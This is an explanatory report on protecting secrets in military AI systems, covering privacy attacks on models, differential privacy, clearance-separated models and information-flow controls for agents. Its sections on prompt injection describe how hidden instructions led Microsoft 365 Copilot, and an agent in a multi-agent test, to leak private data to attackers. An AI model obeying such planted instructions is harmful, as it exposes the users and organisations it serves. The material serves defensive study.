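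In model inversion, an attacker adjusts an artificial image step by step until the model gives it a very high score for a chosen class. For the class "launcher", the result might resemble a typical launcher in the coalition's satellite images, and an enemy could use it to estimate the satellite's viewing angle and how much detail it records. Inversion is more harmful with a face-recognition model, because each class is one person and the typical features of the class are that person's face.

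In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model, on face-recognition models. They gave the attacker full access to the model, as an enemy who captured it would have. When they reconstructed faces from an undefended model, a separate recognition model's top prediction was the right person 88% of the time. Deleting more than 97% of the pixels in each training image did not significantly improve privacy. But the attack failed on a model trained with shuffled labels, which could only memorise its images one by one. Inversion therefore seems to exploit the general features that make a model useful more than its memory of particular images. One defence cut the identification rate to 19%, though such defences also make models easier to fool with altered images.

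An attacker can also get a language model to reproduce passages of its training data word for word, or infer a property of the whole dataset. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) mentions a classifier trained on computer logs that could reveal whether the machines' owners had patched them against two well-known flaws. An enemy might similarly learn which regions the headquarters' images came from.

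### How membership inference works

Training reduces a model's loss on the training records, where loss measures how wrong the model's answers are. In the simplest attack, the attacker therefore guesses that any record with a low loss was in the training set. Many of these guesses are wrong because some records are easy to predict. A language model will predict the next word of a routine weather report well whether or not developers trained it on that report.

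Carlini and colleagues' stronger attack allows for how easy each record is:

1. Train many reference models on similar data, some with the record and some without it.
2. Measure each reference model's loss on the record and fit one bell curve to the losses of each group.
3. Measure the target model's loss on the same record.
4. At that loss, divide the height of the "with" curve by the height of the "without" curve.

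Suppose the loss on one version of the memo averages 1.0 in models trained with it and 2.0 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If the drafting model's loss is 0.9, that loss is about 11 times as likely if the version was in the training data as if it was not. The official who received that version is still probably innocent, because this evidence raises the probability of guilt from 0.1% to only about 1.1%.

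### Why average accuracy hides the danger

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of a system's users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes some people completely, while the second is practically useless.

Average accuracy can also exaggerate a danger. In a test on an image classifier, the simple low-loss attack was right 60% of the time, but it found none of the training records when the researchers allowed it to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 records from outside the training data.

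They therefore recommend reporting the attack's true-positive rate (the share of training records it identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of other records it mistakes for training records). In the hunt for the coalition's source, with 999 innocent officials, a false-positive rate of 1% would cast suspicion on about ten of them, and a rate of 0.1% on about one. Only the lower rate comes close to identifying the source. But a security service willing to interrogate ten innocent people can work with the higher one, so testers of military models have reason to report the true-positive rate at both.

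### Leakage from recent language models

Developers usually pre-train a language model on a huge general collection of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller, specialised one. They would most likely introduce secret reports during fine-tuning, and membership inference works best on data used at that stage.

Even strong attacks have had only modest success on pre-trained models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to attack models of up to one billion parameters. Under typical training conditions, the attack's ROC-AUC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is random guessing. Repeated passes through the training data made the models more vulnerable. Against one model, the attack's ROC-AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten.

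Fine-tuned models leak more training data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a text was used in fine-tuning by counting the short stretches on which the fine-tuned model does better than the original, instead of averaging over the whole document. Across eleven datasets, this raised the average detection rate from 5.2% to 14.6% at a 1% false-positive rate.

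The fine-tuning method makes a large difference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports detection rates of 82.6% to 99.0%, again at 1% false positives, for three models fine-tuned by adjusting every parameter. With LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of extra ones, the rates fell to between 1.5% and 17.6%. LoRA is also cheaper, so the headquarters would have good reason to use it. However, the 17.6% came from the largest of the three models, which has seven billion parameters, a small number by current standards.

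Attackers can sometimes recover the training text itself. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting long passages of published books from commercial models of 2025. Some attempts recovered nearly a whole book, but most recovered 10% or less. Famous books probably appear in training data many times, so a secret report that appears once should be harder to extract.

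Some tests understate this risk. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports results for Llama 2, an older open model, on *The Great Gatsby*. A test that took only the model's most likely continuation extracted 7.24% of the passages, while one that also counted passages likely to emerge over repeated tries found 20.91%.

A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 records that their membership attack rated most likely to be training data, and 713 of them were. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that overall membership scores can conceal leakage concentrated in individual records. Testers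 at the headquarters would therefore need separate results for the records whose exposure could get someone killed.

### What differential privacy guarantees

All these tests share a weakness, which is that somebody may invent a better attack next year. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack can achieve, even if the enemy has captured the model and knows every other training record. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models:

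Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Training has to be partly random, so that the same data can produce different models. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

To see what this means for an attacker, let D include the memo and D′ leave it out. Let S contain every model that would lead the attacker to conclude that the memo was in the training data. The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so:

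true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% has at most about a 0.7% chance of detecting the memo, whatever method they use. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit. Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit, but it only rules out detection rates above 99.97%. A model trained at ε = 8 may still resist every known attack, but evidence for that has to come from testing rather than from the guarantee.

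Developers usually obtain the guarantee by adding noise during training. They repeat these steps many times:

1. Pick a random batch of records, so that an attacker cannot tell which records affected a given step.
2. For each record, calculate the change to the model's parameters that would reduce the loss on that record.
3. If the change is larger than a fixed limit, shrink it to the limit.
4. Add up the changes, add random noise to the total, and update the model.

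Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, in this way. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), each training step combined about 518,000 sequences of text and used a noise multiplier of 0.61. The noise in any one direction is therefore typically about 0.61 times the most a single sequence can contribute, which helps to hide that sequence. A pattern shared by hundreds of thousands of sequences adds up to far more than the noise, so the model can still learn it.

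### One record or one secret

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times, and under the guarantee each copy of a repeated sequence counts as a separate record. A long report would fill several sequences even if it appeared only once.

Military secrets can spread much further. A source inside an enemy ministry might write a dozen reports, which analysts quote and daily summaries repeat. If several records contain the same secret, their ε values add up. For 20 records at ε = 2, the joint value is 40. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the guarantee weakens quickly:

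| Records containing the secret | Joint ε | Highest detection rate the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 20 | 40 | Practically 100% |

These are worst cases, and the real leakage may be much smaller. To bring the joint ε for 20 records down to 2, developers would have to train at ε = 0.1 per record, which takes far more noise. They could instead count everything from one source as a single record, but that also takes more noise, and someone would have to find every document that quotes the source.

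Some secrets are shared across many records, and differential privacy isn't designed to hide them. It is meant to let a model learn what many records have in common while hiding what is peculiar to any one of them. This suits a hospital, where a model can learn general medical knowledge while each patient's details stay secret. But every image in the headquarters' training set shows what the satellite can see, and the model can't learn to recognise launchers in those images without also learning something about the satellite. That shared information may itself be secret, and changing ε doesn't solve the problem.

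### What the noise costs

VaultGemma scored far below Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without noise, and on some tests little better than GPT-2, a model from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

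Google's researchers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap may have other causes, because VaultGemma, their privately trained model, uses the training data and recipe of the older Gemma 2. A check of about a million training passages found memorised text in every ordinary Gemma model but none in VaultGemma.

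A privately trained model can generate false claims about what it failed to learn. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) checked each claim in encyclopaedia articles written by models. On science topics, an average of 39.5% of the claims from VaultGemma, which was trained privately, were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included the original articles and GPT-2's could not have.

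In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on a dataset of invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared only once per pass. With noise, at ε = 13 or below, it learned none, including those that appeared 60 times per pass. The dataset was tiny, and noisy training works better with large ones, but military data can be scarce too. If the headquarters has three photographs of a new type of launcher, a guarantee that limits the influence of each photograph also limits what the model can learn from all three. A drafting model trained with noise on intelligence reports might protect the source but give the wrong location for a launcher.

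### Leaving secrets out

A model cannot leak a record that never influenced it. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes companies that keep classified documents in searchable libraries outside the model. When an analyst asks a question, the system retrieves only documents that the analyst may see, and the model uses them to answer. Many such systems then delete the exchange. An analyst working on Iraq who asked about spies in China would get no answer, because neither the library nor the model's training data would contain one. Several of the people quoted in the article sell these systems or used to sell them, but the argument about training data is sound. The remaining risk comes from the documents that the system reads while it runs.

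This approach suits the headquarters' drafting model, which can learn to write from public text. It suits the image model less well, because a model trained on commercial satellite photographs would probably miss more launchers in images from a secret sensor that records different details. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German that the problem is a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much", but feed it too little and it cannot do its job. Torp and colleagues' experiment with deleted pixels showed that leaving out part of each record is not a dependable compromise.

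### Separate models for separate clearances

Another option is to train one model on Secret data and another on Top Secret data, and to let people use only the models they are cleared for. This follows from the UK Ministry of Defence's rule that a model must have at least the same classification as its training data. Developers can fine-tune a copy of an unclassified model on Secret data, then fine-tune a copy of that on Top Secret data, as long as nothing passes from a more classified model to a less classified one. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon already runs commercial models on both classified and unclassified systems, with different suppliers and security levels, though the models on classified systems were not necessarily trained on classified data.

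Two or three levels would be manageable, but need-to-know is harder because it divides people with the same clearance into many groups. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares data for such systems, told German that if every analyst's assistant had learned all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". With ten compartments, analysts could hold 1,023 combinations of access, and nobody would train a separate model for each. Developers could instead train ten LoRA add-ons, one per compartment, and load only those the user is entitled to. Each add-on could still leak its own data to anyone who uses it, so an agency would have to accept that everyone in a compartment may learn anything in it.

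Training a separate model for each classification level also limits what each model can learn. If the only images of a new launcher are Top Secret, the Secret model that partner nations use may miss it, which may put their troops in danger. No published trial appears to have measured how much accuracy separate models lose.

### Removing data after training

Machine unlearning tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model. The headquarters might want this if it discovered that a source's reports had entered the training data by mistake. The reliable way is to delete the reports and retrain from scratch, which is slow and expensive for a large model. Developers can reduce the retraining by splitting the data into, say, 50 parts, training a separate small model on each and combining their answers. Removing one record then requires retraining only one of these models, or 2% of the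 work. But if 20 reports containing the secret are scattered at random, they will fall into about 17 parts, so developers will have to repeat about a third of the training. Models trained on a fiftieth of the data are also likely to be less accurate.

Faster methods adjust the existing model until it no longer reproduces the unwanted text. Showing that the information is gone is much harder. A model may no longer repeat a report but still answer questions based on it, and further fine-tuning can bring back material that seemed to be gone. Testers can run membership inference on the deleted records, but an attack may fail only because it was too weak.

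Unlearning can draw attention to a secret. A partner who kept the old version of the model could compare it with the new one, and the differences might reveal what the headquarters wanted to remove. If an enemy has already captured a copy, changing the headquarters' own model will not remove the reports from that copy.

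## Controlling what a running system may read and release

A model with no secrets in its parameters can still leak the documents it reads while it runs. The headquarters therefore needs rules that set, for each request, which documents the drafting model may read and who may receive the result.

### No reading up, no writing down

The Bell–LaPadula model is the classical set of rules for computers that hold secrets at several levels. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed it in the early 1970s to formalise the US defence department's policy. Every document and user session has a label made up of a level, such as Secret, and a set of compartments, such as "imagery". One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. A session may read a document only if the session's label dominates the document's, and may write to it only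 if the document's label dominates the session's.

The ban on writing down guards against malicious software. A trustworthy analyst could run a program containing hidden code that copies Top Secret text into an unclassified file. If the computer blocks all writing to lower classification levels, the hidden code cannot do this.

People still need to pass some information to lower classification levels. An analyst who has read a Top Secret report can open a Secret session and type a version without the sensitive details, because the agency trusts the analyst to leave them out. A language model can also write such a version, but nobody has good grounds for trusting it to leave the details out. If it reads nine Secret documents and one Top Secret one, any sentence in its answer may depend on the Top Secret one, so the cautious choice is to label the whole answer Top Secret. *Agent Security is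 a Systems Problem* (2026) traces this difficulty to the way the model processes its input as one stream of tokens, which leaves engineers to choose which parts to label and track separately. Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Candour*, add that checks on files cannot catch a secret in an answer that never existed as a file.

### One request, step by step

Suppose nation A runs the headquarters and nations B and C are its partners. An officer from B asks which launchers can reach B's brigade. The library holds three relevant documents:

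| Document | Content | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Image report | A launcher in a wood, seen at 09:40 | A, B and C |
| B's own report | Villagers heard heavy vehicles near the wood | A and B |
| Satellite timetable | When the satellite passes overhead | A |

The system handles the request in five steps:

1. It establishes who is asking, along with their nation, clearance and current task. If an intruder has taken over the officer's account, every later check works correctly for the wrong person.
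2. It searches the library and removes anything the officer may not read, so the model receives only the first two documents. If this filter fails, the timetable enters the model's input and may appear in the answer.
3. The filter relies on each document's label. If a clerk marked the timetable as readable by B, the filter lets it through, and so does every later check. If the clerk marked the image report for A only, the officer never hears about the launcher.
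4. The system labels the answer. Only nations that may read both sources may read the answer, which leaves A and B. If the label gets lost, for example when someone pastes the text into a new file, C could later receive B's report.
5. Before sending the answer, a release check compares its label with the recipient. If this check fails, nothing is left to stop a mistake from an earlier step.

Software can easily compare security labels. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a scheme that turns classification levels into numbers and adds compartments and release limits such as NOFORN, which bars release to foreign nationals. Choosing the right label is much harder, and automation also enforces wrong labels more consistently.

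*A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposes tying document retrieval to NATO clearance levels. *SD-RAG* (2026) removes restricted material before it reaches the model, rather than instructing the model not to disclose it, because a prompt injection can override such instructions. This is safer, but *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that controls on retrieval commonly make the system less useful, slower or worse at finding documents.

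Srivastav and colleagues prefer to show the model the full material and train it to adjust the detail to the reader's role. An officer from A might get a launcher's coordinates, while one from C learns only that a launcher is in range. On business and medical records, their models disclosed an appropriate amount 53–90% of the time, compared with 7–51% for other methods. This could help stop the system from wrongly withholding information, but even in the best result, one answer in ten had the wrong level of detail. The method also assumes that other defences have verified the user's role and stopped prompt injection. The headquarters could use it to adjust detail within documents that the reader may see, but should not rely on it to hide the timetable.

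The Pentagon is also adding checks at the boundaries of its networks. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads the Pentagon's network agency, will not let a corps commander's "dirty data" into the Secret-level network until it has crossed a security appliance. The department aims to reach its target level of "zero trust", a design that keeps checking users and data already inside the network, by the end of fiscal 2027. Security appliances can enforce a marking, but a correctly formatted summary with the wrong marking would still get through.

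### How reading becomes disclosure

Prompt injection can make a model disclose information if the model reads text from an attacker, has access to information the attacker wants, and has some way to send it out. The drafting model needs all three to do its job. Checks on the user do not help, because the model works with the user's permissions. An officer from A is allowed to read the satellite timetable, so a model working for that officer is allowed to read it too, even while it is following instructions that the enemy hid in an intercepted message. If the model can use tools that change things, such as one that flags objects for strike review, hidden text could also cause a wrong action.

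The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that an outsider only had to send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal files, follow the instructions and put confidential details in its answer. The employee's software then sent those details to an outside server without the employee clicking anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, that leaked data only if the user clicked a link.

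Several safeguards failed in turn. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed them because they were worded like an ordinary business request. A filter on outgoing links didn't cover every kind of link. The list of approved destinations included a Microsoft service that could pass data on to other sites. Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it before they published their findings in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

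*Conflux* (2026) proves a limit on what training a better classifier can achieve. Suppose the words "send this to C" appear in the drafting model's input, written by an authorised officer in one case and planted by the enemy in another. If everything else the defence receives is identical, it must allow both or block both. Only the record of who wrote the words distinguishes the cases, and that record is outside the model. A defence that uses only the user's request and what happens inside the model therefore cannot guarantee that it blocks every unauthorised action. Records alone aren't enough either, because they can show which actions are permitted but not which of them would help the user.

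### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control makes such records part of the system. Microsoft's version for AI agents is called FIDES, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it works:

1. Every piece of data gets two labels as it enters the system. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it.
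2. Anything the model writes inherits the strictest combination. It is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read it.
3. Before the agent sends data or takes another consequential action, fixed code checks the labels. Depending on the policy, it may require that only trusted data influenced the decision, that every recipient may read the data, or both.

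The model can propose anything, including what an attacker instructs it to propose, but it cannot change the labels or the code that checks them.

On its own, this scheme blocks too much, because one untrusted email makes everything after it untrusted. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted text with a placeholder before the planning model sees it. A quarantined model with no tools can read and summarise the hidden text, and the summary is hidden from the planning model behind another placeholder. The system can also limit the quarantined model to a yes or no answer, so an instruction in the hidden text can affect the plan through only one bit of information.

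Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that includes planted attacks. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its checks switched on. The share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking shows the cost:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
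|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

A stronger model reduced the cost. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Costa and colleagues' count of zero excludes attacks that changed only the text of an answer, without changing the agent's actions or sending data to the wrong person. Their example is an email that tells the model to write an empty summary. Such attacks matter a great deal to the headquarters, because an intercepted message that made the drafting model leave out one launcher would pass the same checks and cause a wrong withholding. Costa and colleagues suggest also requiring a message's content to be trusted, but then the headquarters could never send out a summary of an intercepted message.

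FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data. Suppose the agent sends C a routine greeting only on days when the satellite has seen something. Every greeting has a harmless label, but C can learn from its arrival that the satellite has seen something. Costa and colleagues judged that blocking such indirect signals would make agents nearly useless.

### CaMeL and the systems of 2026

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also published in 2025, fixes the plan before the system reads anything untrusted. A model that receives only the user's request writes a short program, a quarantined model processes the untrusted text, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that every model tested with CaMeL resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks, even without rules on data flows.

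Papers differ on how much CaMeL and FIDES reduce task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls CaMeL's performance comparable to that of an undefended system. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of up to 30% in task completion, citing the FIDES and CaMeL papers. FIDES lost more than that on banking and messaging tasks.

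A group of agents can still be attacked when each one is protected separately. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one CaMeL agent read a database and another sent messages. The coordinating agent copied untrusted text from the database into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated the text as coming from its user and emailed private data to an attacker. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% when the agents also passed untrusted data through a separate channel. This last version completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

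Kolluri and colleagues reduced the need for human approval in a different way, by telling the planning model the labels and rules so that it can avoid breaking them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, their system, Prudentia, completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50% for FIDES. An ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24% without asking.

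The strongest test, reported in *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), used a current model, GPT-6.2 Sol, with access to a command line. The paper assumes that an attacker takes full control of the model's output as soon as the model reads the planted text, so the result does not depend on the model resisting. All 51 attacks succeeded against an unrestricted agent, but none of 40 succeeded against the paper's label-tracking system, also called Flowsh. Without human approvals, completion of harmless office tasks fell from 94% to 59%.

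All of Flowsh's failures came on tasks that involved both secret and untrusted data. It completed only 6 of 27 runs of those tasks, or 22%, but all 24 runs of the others. The headquarters' drafting model combines intercepted messages with secret reports every day, so the 22% is probably a better guide to how it would perform than the overall 59%. It might do even worse, because coalition rules would forbid sending secret data to someone not entitled to it, which Flowsh allowed as long as nothing untrusted had influenced the agent.

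With a simulated person available to approve blocked actions, Flowsh completed 78% of the mixed tasks. It asked for about one approval per completed task, compared with nearly seven for an agent that had to ask about every action it could not prove safe. The simulated approver never made a mistake, but Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

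The rules also have to be complete. *SPA* (2026) notes that some newer systems replace simple labels with detailed rules for each tool. These rules can express more than labels, but the guarantee then depends on someone writing every rule correctly.

### Secrets that no single release contains

Suppose the headquarters sends C a warning, with a place and a time, whenever the satellite spots a launcher. C may read all of these warnings. After a few weeks, an analyst in C notices that all the times fall within ten minutes of 09:40 or 21:15, and works out the satellite's timetable. The release check was correct to pass each warning, because each label described only one warning and the secret timetable was revealed by the pattern across many.

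*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) calls this composition and says that controls on individual steps address it least. Stricter limits on each step may not help, because a chain of agents can leak far more than the limit set for each agent, as *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows. Lawrence reported that faster declassification under the Pentagon's ACME trial could add to the problem.

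An audit of accumulated releases records what each partner has received and checks, before each new release, what the whole collection would reveal. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this idea in 119 invented scenarios. Each defending agent held a harmless table, such as one matching customer numbers to names, and an attacker questioned the agents in turn to piece together a secret. Two of the models tested blocked only 31–39% of sensitive questions when they reasoned step by step about each one. When agents also estimated what the questioner already knew, they blocked 89–97%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 65–76% to 53–62%. Agents that pooled their records and refused if any one objected blocked 86–90% and succeeded on 66–70% of harmless tasks.

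At the headquarters, audit software could compare the times in past warnings with the timetable and alert a release officer if they match too closely. The officer might then round the times in future warnings to the nearest six hours. This works only because somebody listed the timetable as a secret and realised that sighting times could reveal it, so the audit would miss any secret that nobody had thought to protect like this.

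It also cannot track what a partner learns elsewhere, such as from its own radar, newspapers or another partner. The headquarters could assume that B and C share everything, but then each answer to B would reduce what it could safely tell C. Refusals can also give information away. If the system refuses only when the next answer would complete a secret, the questioner can infer from a refusal that the guess was close. The audit record would be one of the headquarters' most sensitive files, because it combines everything the headquarters has released with the secrets it compares those releases against.

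### When partners receive nothing

Strict labels have caused over-classification since before Bell and LaPadula. Under a 1969 rule called the high-water mark, every file a user opened took on the highest classification of anything open at the time, so classifications rose over time. If someone checked a spelling while writing a Secret report, the unclassified dictionary became Secret.

AI agents have the same problem, now called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks in which some steps introduced sensitive data. Strict labels spread less when a few dedicated agents handled the sensitive steps, or when agents communicated directly instead of through a coordinator. Adding agents also helped, but it created more connections to monitor. No arrangement stopped the spread, so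 they conclude that such systems need some way to lower a label. The simulation involved no language model and no real work, but the conclusion follows from the rule that labels can only become stricter.

Suppose B may read 90% of the documents at a coalition headquarters. If a summary draws on ten of them at random, the chance that B may read all ten is 35%. With 20 documents, it is 12%. The real chances may be higher because documents on one subject often share the same restrictions, but a summary that draws on more documents will still tend to have fewer permitted readers. If the documents B may not read are removed before the model drafts the summary, B can read the summary, but it may omit a launcher that appears only in a restricted document.

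A label rule does not account for the harm that withholding a warning can cause. The earlier threshold allowed the release of an urgent warning with up to a 9% chance of being sensitive, whereas a strict label rule allows no such chance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much each output reveals about its sources. Officers could then weigh the harm of a leak against that of a missed warning. But the estimates could be wrong, and the headquarters would lose the firm guarantee that made labels attractive.

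Lowering a secrecy label safely is difficult to automate. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) has a separate model compare each proposed output with the protected records and approve it only if the two are unrelated. This suits a personal assistant that should never mention its owner's health, but it would block most military warnings, because a warning about a launcher is related to the image that showed it. Kolluri and colleagues gave Prudentia no general power to lower labels, because the right decision depends so much on the situation, and they prefer to ask a person about each action.

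A fixed form might be a workable compromise. Suppose a warning to B can contain only one of 100 map squares, one of four launcher types and one of four six-hour periods. That allows 1,600 different messages, so each carries at most about 11 bits of information, whatever an enemy has hidden in the model's input. The contents could still be false. A hundred warnings could also together carry about 130 characters of text, enough for a short timetable, so the headquarters would still need to audit the forms it had sent.

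Ordinary software could also compare the full list of launchers with the list B is about to receive. If B's list omitted a launcher in range of B's brigade, the software would alert a release officer, who could send the form. This check would not require a language model to judge what is secret, but it would help B only if the officer responded before the launcher fired.

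## What happens when protections are combined

The headquarters wants an image model that camouflage cannot fool and that reveals little about the secret photographs it was trained on. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images with the most damaging alterations that software can find, helps the model resist camouflage. Differentially private training, which limits each record's influence on the model and adds noise to mask it, helps prevent leaks. Researchers have mostly developed and tested the two separately, and each changes a model in ways that can undermine the other.

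### How robust training can increase leakage

Adversarial training uses altered versions of each training image, so each image affects the model's answers to many similar ones and can leave a clearer trace in the model. Models usually resist alterations much better on their training images than on new ones, and an attacker can use this difference to help infer which images were in the training data.

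Suppose an adversarially trained model correctly classifies 96% of its training images after an attacker alters them, but only 50% of altered new images. The attacker guesses that an image was in the training data if the model classifies the altered version correctly, and that it wasn't if the model gets it wrong. If half the images the attacker tries come from the training data, 73% of these guesses are right. Now suppose an ordinary model correctly classifies all of its unaltered training images and 95% of unaltered new ones. Guessing the same way from unaltered images is then right only 52.5% of the time.

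Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal found in 2019 that robust training often made image models more vulnerable to membership inference. Torp and colleagues recount that later researchers studied how this effect varies with the size of the alterations and of the training set. Others found that attackers could often copy adversarially trained models more effectively.

Adversarial training also changes which features a model relies on. An ordinary model may recognise a launcher partly by its outline and partly by faint textures that no person would notice. An attacker can cancel those textures by changing each pixel slightly, so adversarial training makes the model rely more on the outline. That reliance makes the launcher easier for an enemy analyst to recognise in an image reconstructed by model inversion, because an outline means more to a person than texture patterns do.

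### How private training can weaken robustness

Private training limits how much each record can change the model in a single update. Unusual images tend to produce the largest updates, so the limit reduces their influence most. At the headquarters, these might be the images the model most needs to study, such as those of launchers half hidden under trees. In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) found that a privately trained model for handwritten digits remained very sensitive to small changes in some images. The noise that private training adds also slows learning, and a model that has not finished learning is easier to fool.

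*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) supports this with a mathematical analysis of small networks. It derives an upper limit on a model's error under attack and finds that the limit rises with the amount of privacy noise. This does not prove that the actual error also rises.

Measurements of how private training affects robustness are mixed. Wu and colleagues tested ordinary and private models with randomised smoothing, which uses a noisy vote to certify that small changes to an input won't change the answer. On small colour photographs, private training cut the share of images with correct, certified answers from 9.5% to 3.3%. On handwritten digits, it raised that share from 83.6% to 88.3%. Torp and colleagues cite two papers that found private training could make models easier to fool and one that found private models could be robust.

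Smoothing can also protect some secrets. *Robust Privacy* (2026) considers an attacker who sees a model's answer and tries to infer details of the input. An answer that stays the same for many similar inputs reveals less about which one the model received. In one test, smoothing kept accuracy at 98.4% while the attack succeeded 21% of the time. Private training achieved a similar attack rate only when accuracy fell to 61.7%. Smoothing protects the image that the headquarters is checking today, but it gives no guarantee about the images used for training.

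### The Dartmouth experiments

Torp and colleagues, who work at Dartmouth College, measured how much robustness goes with protection against model inversion. They compared 18 face-recognition models, some of them undefended. They reconstructed faces from each model and separately altered photographs to make it misidentify people. These are the results for one type of network on one set of faces:

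| Defence | Reconstructions identified as the right person | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on slightly altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% |

BiDO and MID penalise a model for retaining detail about its inputs. TL-DMI starts with a network trained on public images and uses the private photographs to train only its later layers. TL-DMI looks like a good defence in the other columns but not in the last, where an attacker could change each brightness value by up to 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

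The team then fitted a formula that predicts leakage from a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs and on photographs altered by up to 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. The formula explained about 95% of the variation in leakage (R² = 0.95). Accuracy on ordinary photographs added little to the prediction once the formula included the three measures of accuracy on altered photographs.

According to the formula, each percentage-point reduction in leakage was associated with a drop in accuracy of 0.31 points under the largest alterations, 5.4 points under the middle ones and 0.91 points under the smallest. The 5.4 figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 58.3), and in a simpler version of the formula, the relationship for middle-sized alterations could not be distinguished from zero. Each figure also applies only if accuracy at the other sizes stays the same, which is unlikely in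 practice. Because the formula has several adjustable numbers and was fitted to only 18 models, it could fit them closely without predicting new cases well.

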